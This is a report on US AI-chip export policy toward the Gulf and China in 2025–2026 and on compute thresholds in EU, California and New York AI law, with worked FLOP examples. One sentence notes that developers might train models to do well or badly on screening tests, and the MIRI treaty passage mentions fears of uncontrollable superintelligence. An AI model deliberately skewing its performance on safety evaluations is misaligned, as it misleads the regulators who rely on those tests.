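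### The Gulf agreements

President Trump visited the Gulf the same week that Commerce abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The trip produced AI infrastructure agreements worth billions of dollars, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). The number of chips is known only from press accounts. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. One fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centers in the country.

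If all of these were B300s, one year's imports would total 30 billion TPP, 38 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to the Emirates for three years. The division of ownership was the main safeguard, since an American owner answers to US authorities and decides who may use the chips. Commerce also said American companies would operate the data centers. At Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, G42 would build the site and OpenAI and Oracle would run it. A rack of 72 B300s draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so one gigawatt can power about 500,000 chips, not counting cooling. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in October 2026 that G42 expected to have the first 200 megawatts running that year, on a campus planned for five gigawatts.

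In May 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply 18,000 GB300s to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, and possibly several hundred thousand chips over five years.

The licenses came more slowly and covered far fewer chips. Microsoft received one in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s to the Emirates, or about 19,000 H100s by TPP. In November, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to conditions that included security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 is counted as one B300 processor, 35,000 of them have a total TPP of 2.1 billion, or 2.7 times the old country allocation. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two such processors, which would double the total. Even then, G42's license covered less than one year of its reported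 share.

In July 2026 the administration largely dropped quantity limits for the Emirates through a new rule that let the Emirati government and approved companies obtain AI chips without a license. The approved companies included G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies such as Amazon and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reported that G42 could now buy without limit but had to become an American company within nine months, and that critics feared it would rent computing power to China. BIS also promised to review applications favorably if they involved MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by a company tied to Trump's family, according to *Trump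 admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

Policy toward China also changed through individual deals. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay just under the 2023 limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China under such licenses.

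This arrangement put a price on exports but did not limit their number. It was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for license applications. Few sales followed, mainly because Chinese regulators had begun to discourage companies from buying the H20. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from about $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, according to VectorShift. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, blamed "geopolitical issues" and growing competition in China, as recorded in Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

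### The January 2026 rule for China

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip, and AMD's MI325X. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. A chip qualified for case-by-case review if it was already on sale in the United States and had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

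| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS evidently set the limits to fit existing products, since the MI325X is less than 1 percent below the TPP limit. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 2023 threshold of 4,800 and nearly seven times the H20's.

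The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American order for advanced chips or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The first condition can be checked against an order book, but the second is much harder to prove because TSMC makes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on closely related production lines, and any H200 made for China uses capacity that might have gone to other chips.

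An independent American laboratory also had to test a sample from every shipment to confirm its TPP, memory and connection speeds. The laboratory chose the sample itself and could not be under Chinese control or have a financial stake in the sale. Because the tests had to take place on US soil, H200s made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States on their way to China. A parallel US tariff of 25 percent applied when the chips arrived, which gave the government a share of each sale without formally taxing exports.

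The exporter also had to confirm that the chips were not for military, intelligence or weapons work, describe the Chinese buyer's physical security, and explain how the buyer would screen its own customers. If the buyer planned to rent out the chips, BIS wanted a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Buyers and their cloud customers could not give the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application unless BIS agreed.

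Most of this evidence would come from the buyer. The rule said that BIS would routinely check the certifications by any method it chose, but it did not require inspections in China after delivery, although Congress had required post-delivery inspections for supercomputers in 1997. The laboratory tests could establish what a chip could do, but not who would use it a year later.

### A ceiling tied to American sales

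The rule also capped volume. Exports of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of the amount that US customers had bought for use in the United States, measured in TPP:

maximum exports to China = 0.5 × total US sales of the product to date.

Suppose American customers have bought 400,000 H200s. Their combined TPP is 400,000 × 15,832 = 6.33 billion, so China may receive half of that, about 3.2 billion TPP, or 200,000 chips. That is four times the Diffusion Rule's default country allocation. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, a single cluster of 200,000 H200s would perform 10^26 operations in 15 days.

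The ceiling for China rises with cumulative US sales. If American customers buy another 100,000 H200s, it rises by 50,000 without any decision by BIS. The count starts with a product's first commercial sale in the United States, so all earlier US sales of the H200 counted toward the total from the day the rule took effect. The ceiling never falls, because chips still count after American companies scrap them. China could therefore end up with more than half as many working H200s as the United States. The ceiling's growth slows only when American customers move on to newer products.

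Each product has its own ceiling, and the ceilings add up. The H100 also met the technical limits, so its large US sales could allow exports in addition to those of the H200. A chip made only for China, like the H800 of 2023, would have a ceiling of zero. This removed the incentive to design versions just below a limit, at least for chips that need a license.

BIS explained that the conditions should keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A ratio suits that goal better than a fixed number, which soon becomes outdated as the market grows. It is less suited to other goals, such as keeping China from training a model that could assist in cyberattacks or weapons design. That danger depends on how much compute a Chinese developer has, and additional American purchases don't reduce it. The ratio is also a poor measure of the overall balance between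 the two countries, because it compares them one chip model at a time and ignores the Blackwell chips that only American companies could buy.

### What China bought

The ceiling had little practical effect because China's government restricted purchases more tightly than the United States did. On the day BIS issued the rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had described China as "rejecting" the H200.

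By May, Commerce had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* cites a Financial Times report that the licenses allowed up to 100,000 H200s per company. If all ten had that allowance, the total would be a million chips, or 20 times the old country allocation. American customers would have needed to buy two million H200s for that total to fall within the ceiling.

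But each purchase also needed approval from China's economic planning agency. In July 2026 BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports under the licenses had been "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first sizable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received about 10,000 chips each. Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep most of their allotted chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run that many.

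Press accounts largely agree that officials in Beijing would let companies buy limited quantities of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from November, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Small numbers had also reached the mainland through intermediaries. The price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, roughly $900,000, so Chinese companies clearly wanted more chips than they could get.

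Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Kress, by then interim chief executive, said on November 17 that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and that its forecast for the next quarter included none. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

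At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion pays for 80,000 to 96,000 chips. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would cost at least $15 billion at those prices, so Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of them as sales. By comparison, Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that China's Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each 910C has a TPP of about 12,800.

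| Quantity | TPP (billions) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H200s bought with $2.4 billion | 1.3–1.5 | 80,000–96,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 9.5 | 600,000 |
| Huawei's planned 910C output for 2026 | 7.7 | 485,000 |

The recorded sales therefore added computing power equal to about a fifth or sixth of Huawei's planned output for the year of its main chip, the 910C. Releasing the Hong Kong stockpile would more than double the new supply from the 910C that year. The comparison is rough and probably understates the H200's value, because TPP excludes its faster memory and Nvidia's better software. The full stockpile would be only 4 percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026.

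Chinese companies also bought weaker Nvidia chips that the volume limit did not cover. According to the Reuters story on the stockpile, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which complied with the export limits. Their combined list price was more than $35 billion, over 14 times the value of the recorded H200 sales.

### Dependence and supply

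Supporters of selling chips to China want its developers to remain dependent on American technology. AI programmers have spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips, and switching to Huawei's takes time and money. If Chinese companies can keep buying from Nvidia, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei loses revenue and customers who would help it find and fix problems. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Kessler argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

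Opponents want to deny Chinese AI companies computing power to preserve the American lead. They can accept that Nvidia's sales hurt Huawei and still object, because a Chinese laboratory with 100,000 more H200s can train larger models and run more experiments this year, while any benefit from dependence comes later and is uncertain. Dependence also gives the United States less leverage than the word implies, because it can stop future deliveries, but chips already in China will keep working for years.

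Much of the disagreement is about whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Huawei could make as many chips as its customers wanted, each H200 sold to China might replace a Huawei chip, and China's total computing power would change little. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, each H200 adds almost all of its computing power to China's total. The evidence from 2026 points to the second case. A threefold price increase is a sign of shortage, and Chinese officials were protecting domestic chipmakers' sales by reserving inference work for their chips.

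Beijing's conduct also weakens the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on them. Its officials decided how many H200s to admit and for what purpose, and they favored training, where Chinese chips were least able to compete. China could use American chips to fill a gap while its own industry kept a guaranteed market. Supporters' best reply is that Chinese companies paid three times as much for scarce servers under this policy and still wanted Nvidia's products, so they might resist switching to Huawei as long as they have a choice. That would be a reason to offer the chips, but it doesn't show that sales on the scale Beijing permitted would slow Huawei down.

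A volume limit cannot fully satisfy either side, because sales large enough to take much business from Huawei would also greatly increase China's computing power.

### The March 2026 draft

While BIS was setting terms for China, Commerce was working on a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. Commerce never published the text, so the details below come from press accounts. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported on March 6 that companies would need American permission for nearly all exports of AI chips, to any country. This requirement went further than the Diffusion Rule, which had exempted companies based in allied countries.

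Under the draft, sales for larger clusters would face closer scrutiny. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would get a simple review. Buyers building larger clusters would need advance clearance and might have to accept site visits. If one company would own more than 200,000 GB300s in one country, the host government would also have to make commitments to the United States. In the table, each GB300 counts as one B300 processor, and the last column assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization.

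| Boundary in the draft | TPP | H100s by TPP | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB300s | 60 million | 3,800 | 3.2 years |
| 200,000 GB300s | 12 billion | 758,000 | 6 days |

The lower boundary was a little over twice the Diffusion Rule's yearly exemption for small buyers. The upper boundary was 15 times the rule's default country allocation and more than twice the highest ceiling the rule would have set for an approved operator. A company could in principle own any number of chips if it and its host government accepted the conditions, and one buyer's purchases would not reduce what another could buy.

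This design avoided the Diffusion Rule's most unpopular feature, its fixed national quotas, and applied the closest scrutiny to clusters that could train leading models. But the top level depended on ownership, so five companies could each have held 150,000 chips in one country without triggering any commitment from its government, even if they all rented their chips to the same developer. Negotiated commitments could also be less predictable than a published quota for a government planning a national AI industry. The Gulf agreements had shown how much such terms could vary with the wider relationship between two countries.

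Commerce had sent the draft to other agencies in late February under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation". It withdrew the draft on March 13, and the government website listing the withdrawal included no explanation, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. She called the decision the administration's latest backpedaling in its effort to replace the Biden framework. An unnamed official told her that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) quoted an official as calling the discussions preliminary.

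Three days later, Commerce invited groups of American companies to propose packages of chips, models and other AI technology for export, with government support. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes this program and the tiered review as two parts of one strategy to restrict access to chips while spreading American technology and security standards. Commerce had already withdrawn the tiered review by then.

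## Whether training-run thresholds still catch the strongest models, 2025–2026

The withdrawn draft of March 2026 would have based scrutiny on the size of a buyer's cluster. Trump had already ended federal reporting thresholds for training runs by revoking Executive Order 14110, but California and New York wrote the order's figure of 10^26 operations into state law, and the European Union uses 10^25. By December 2026 there was good evidence that the 10^26 threshold missed some of the strongest models.

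### The thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in early 2026 to bring it close to California's.

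| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Notice of a large run | To the European Commission, within two weeks | None | None |
| Report of a serious incident | To the EU's AI Office, without undue delay | To the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | To an office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
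| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | Over $500 million a year |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Penalties available from | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Only the EU requires a notice about the training run itself. Developers have two weeks to submit it, starting when a model crosses the threshold or when they learn that it will. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total before the main run begins, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. In the notice, they must give the number of FLOP to two significant figures and explain how they estimated it. They must then test the model,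 assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to any company that offers the model in the EU, wherever it is based, and cover both open and closed models.

A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute used to train it, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards are not grounds for an exemption. The Commission can also place a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

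In California, every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model, describing its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only these larger developers face the civil penalty.

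The EU duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028, but went ahead with enforcement for general-purpose models, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a company solely for refusing a request for information.

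Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mills (2026) counts more than 30 recipients in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* but dates the requests to September 1.

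Congress has not enacted a threshold. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to submit systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to an Energy Department evaluation program. Mills reports that a September 2026 bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

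### What counts toward the EU total

A modern model goes through several rounds of training, and developers often use one model to write training material for another. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities:

| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| The main training run, called pretraining | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Later training by the same developer | Failed experiments and research that only teaches the staff better methods |
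| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training any existing models whose weights the developer builds into the new one | Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate |
| | Training separate models that score the new one's answers |

If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed the other 90 to find those 10. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. Developers may choose their own estimation method if, in their best judgment, it is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report.

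The Commission also uses compute to decide which models are general-purpose. Its indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language or that turn text into images or video. It based the number on eight models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The test also considers what a model can do, so a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

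A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission tied the limit to the original model's compute because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. It acknowledged that few modifications were likely to reach the limit in 2025.

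These guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the AI Act. California's law also adds the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run, but it does not mention synthetic data and has no one-third rule. Under that law, it is therefore less clear when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes responsible for it.

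### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and a later modification

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 200 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts at problems and trains on the trillion that score best. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a third of what training on one takes.

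| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 200 billion × 6 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Writing all the attempts | 2 × 200 billion × 5 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Training on the best attempts | 6 × 200 billion × 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | | **1.04 × 10^25** |

The model is just above the EU threshold, so the developer has to notify the Commission. The total includes the attempts as synthetic data, which fits the rule that everything contributing to capabilities counts. Without the discarded attempts, it would be 8.8 × 10^24, below the threshold. The compute for safety tests and for a separate model that grades the attempts does not count.

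With a 30 percent margin of error, a developer could estimate 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and believe it had nothing to report, even though the true figure could be as high as 10.4 × 10^24, above the 10^25 threshold. The same model would be at about a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

A second company that obtains the weights and trains the model further takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on 2 trillion more tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the limit. Training on 3 trillion takes 3.6 × 10^24, so the company would have to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. The original developer has no such allowance, because compute from all its later work on the model adds to the same total.

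The two rules leave a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.15 × 10^25. Under these indicative rules, neither company has to notify anyone, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second added less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still designate the model.

### Less compute for the same ability

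A fixed threshold ages because developers find better training methods. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many tests on a common scale and estimated that gains in algorithmic efficiency amount to about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability after *t* years is

compute needed = original compute ÷ 6^*t*.

An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP two years later (10^26 ÷ 36). The earlier *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, or fell roughly 2.8-fold a year. The table compares the two rates.

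| Years later | FLOP needed at sixfold a year | FLOP needed at 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, an ability that once took 10^26 operations needs fewer than even the EU threshold after about 15 months. At the slower rate, this takes a little over two years. The $140 million rental cost of such a run would fall to about $4 million in two years at the faster rate, which many of the small companies that a high threshold is supposed to spare could afford. Both rates are averages over ordinary tests, and the computing power needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall more slowly or more quickly. Leading companies also keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders will usually lag behind.

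That calculation is about older capabilities coming to need less computing power. The strongest model at any moment may also be below the threshold, even though the richest developers can combine the best methods with the most chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to him, algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

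If Anthropic counts operations the way California does, most of its 2026 models were not "frontier models" under SB 53, and the law did not require a report when Anthropic released them. The company would still need a safety framework if it had trained any model above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold is more useful here because it covers models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. But it can also miss strong models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was trained with only a third of the operations needed to reach the EU threshold.

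Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. Regulators therefore can't count on outsiders to notice when a developer underreports its compute. Ansari (2026) makes a related criticism in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The compute rules he surveyed all rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

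He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because developers use a great deal of compute on experiments that never become part of a released model. A company might use 10^27 operations to find a better training method and then 5 × 10^25 to train the final model. The Commission doesn't count experiments that only teach researchers something, so the model's official total would be 5 × 10^25. Excluding them is reasonable if the purpose is to describe one model, since the same lessons improve every later model too. But the total then omits much of the compute that now drives progress.

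### Distillation and longer answers

Developers can also make a strong small model by distillation, which trains it to imitate a larger model's answers. Suppose a 50-billion-parameter model trains on 5 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of them generated by a 500-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the trillion tokens takes another 10^24. The EU total is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold, because it excludes the compute used to train the larger model, even if that was 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

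One reason to leave the larger model's training out of a distilled model's total is that its developer has already counted it and may distill dozens of small models from it. But the small model can gain much of the larger model's ability in the subjects it was trained on, and its own total does not reflect this. It is less certain that the larger model's training is left out when a company distills its own model. The European Commission treats everything a developer does after a large pretraining run as work on the same model, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed the problem more directly by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

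None of these totals include the compute a model uses to answer questions. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and they do better on hard problems when they can write more. A 200-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 4 × 10^16 to write 100,000, but its training total is the same in both cases.

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated that for some tasks a developer could use about a tenth of the training compute and get the same performance by using 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer. On such tasks, a model trained with 10^25 operations could match one trained with 10^26. The higher running cost would limit how many people could use the model this way, but a state or a criminal group may need only a few very good answers. The trade works best where the user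 can check the answers, as in programming or finding software flaws. Users can also increase the compute per answer after the model is released, when the developer has already reported its training compute.

### Hooker's objection and the first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds like those governments had adopted would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning, and tools that a model uses while answering can all improve its performance with little or no extra training compute. She also criticized governments for choosing specific numbers without explaining them.

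Part of her evidence was that small models kept overtaking much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, released the year before with 22 times as many parameters. The comparison is less dramatic in FLOP, because Meta trained its small model on far more text:

- Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP
- Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

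The newer model therefore needed about a fifth of the compute, a reduction close to one year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues later estimated. This supports Hooker's claim that a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated, but it is weaker evidence that compute gives regulators no information about models of the same generation.

Heim and Koessler respond to this kind of criticism by arguing that compute should only be a first filter before tests. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that regulating abilities directly can come too late, because someone may already have stolen or misused a model by the time its developer discovers what it can do.

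In 2024, a training-compute threshold seemed likely to miss mainly specialized models and older abilities that now took less compute to reach. Kaplan's account shows that it can also miss frontier models. The European Commission can designate models below its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it has to learn about them first. California's law has no procedure for designating models below its own threshold.

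Belfield's proposals assumed that compute would continue to drive progress, and he acknowledged that significant algorithmic improvements would make them much less compelling. Kaplan's evidence does not weaken them quite that much, because access to compute still strongly affects who can do the research. It counts mainly against using the compute of one training run to identify the strongest models.

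### Changing the number

The simplest fix is to update the threshold. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without reopening the AI Act. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues propose raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Ansari also notes that the AI Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

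The EU adopted 10^25 in June 2024, two and a half years before December 2026. If the purpose is to catch a fixed level of ability, and methods improve sixfold a year, the threshold should by now have fallen to

10^25 ÷ 6^2.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is almost exactly where the Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose at all, so nearly every such model would also count as a systemic risk. If the purpose is to catch only the largest runs, and these double every six months as Sastry and colleagues found, the threshold should have risen to

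10^25 × 2^5 = 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The two answers differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. Raising the EU threshold to the higher one would exclude most of the 2026 Claude models, and so would the smaller increase to 10^26. That is a strong argument against raising the threshold for now, even though the current level of 10^25 covers some models that are no longer impressive. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, used nearly four times that much training compute.

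Hooker suggested a relative threshold, which would cover a certain percentage of each year's models. This would adjust automatically, but a developer could not know before training whether its model would be in the top group. A regulator could use the previous year's models instead, but the threshold would then be a year out of date.

### Testing abilities directly

Capability tests measure something much closer to what governments worry about than training compute does, and they catch distilled and efficiently trained models. The EU's legal definition is already based on capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to meet it, and the European Commission may add benchmarks later. But someone has to decide which models to test. If every developer must run expensive tests for biological or cyber risks, the developers of thousands of harmless models will have to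 pay for them. A few cheap tests could screen models first, but developers might then train their models to do well or badly on them. The Commission also expected outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first.

The EU's version is also limited because it compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time, a level the Commission has stated is not fixed. A developer could therefore argue in 2028 that a model as capable as the best of 2026 no longer belongs to the class, even though it would be just as useful to someone planning a cyberattack. A fixed list of dangerous abilities, like the one in Executive Order 14110, avoids this problem.

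### Thresholds on revenue or spending

A threshold can also apply to a company instead of a single training run. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that regulators select developers by features such as annual spending on AI research and development. This spending includes the experiments, the distillation and much of the inference that a total for training compute leaves out, and a company can't get below the limit by training one model more efficiently. A company-level threshold also suits risks that arise inside a company before any release. Accountants would have to agree on what counts as AI research, particularly at a conglomerate that uses AI in all its products.

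Revenue is easier to verify but is less closely related to danger. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a very strong model before it sells anything, while a retailer with $500 million in sales may do no AI research. California and New York avoid covering such retailers by requiring both high revenue and a training run above 10^26 operations. But the revenue tests don't help when the compute threshold becomes outdated, because a company that keeps every model below 10^26 is exempt however much it earns. To fix this, the legislatures would have to let high spending trigger the duties on its own.

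Spending would probably be a better first filter than training compute in 2026, because only a handful of companies spend enough to compete at the frontier and all of them are known. It would still miss a small developer with a dangerous specialized model or a distilled copy, so regulators would also need capability tests or the power to designate models. Training compute would remain useful as one item in a developer's report and, because it is available before a run, as early notice of unusually large runs.

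### Federal action against individual models

The federal government turned to controlling models directly in June 2026. An executive order from President Trump called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of closed models above a published number of operations, but this time Commerce chose two specific models. This approach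 lets officials restrict a strong model even if it took little compute to train, but gives developers less warning of what will be restricted. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

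## Proposals for worldwide limits on clusters and training runs, 2025–2026

California, New York and the European Union let developers train models of any size, as long as they follow certain rules. Some researchers instead want governments to agree on a worldwide limit on the number of operations used in training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted such a treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, because they fear that its developers could not control it and that it might kill everyone. The treaty would halt its development until researchers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades.

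### The draft treaty

The treaty has four main limits:

- nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations;
- nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further, if it dates from before the treaty;
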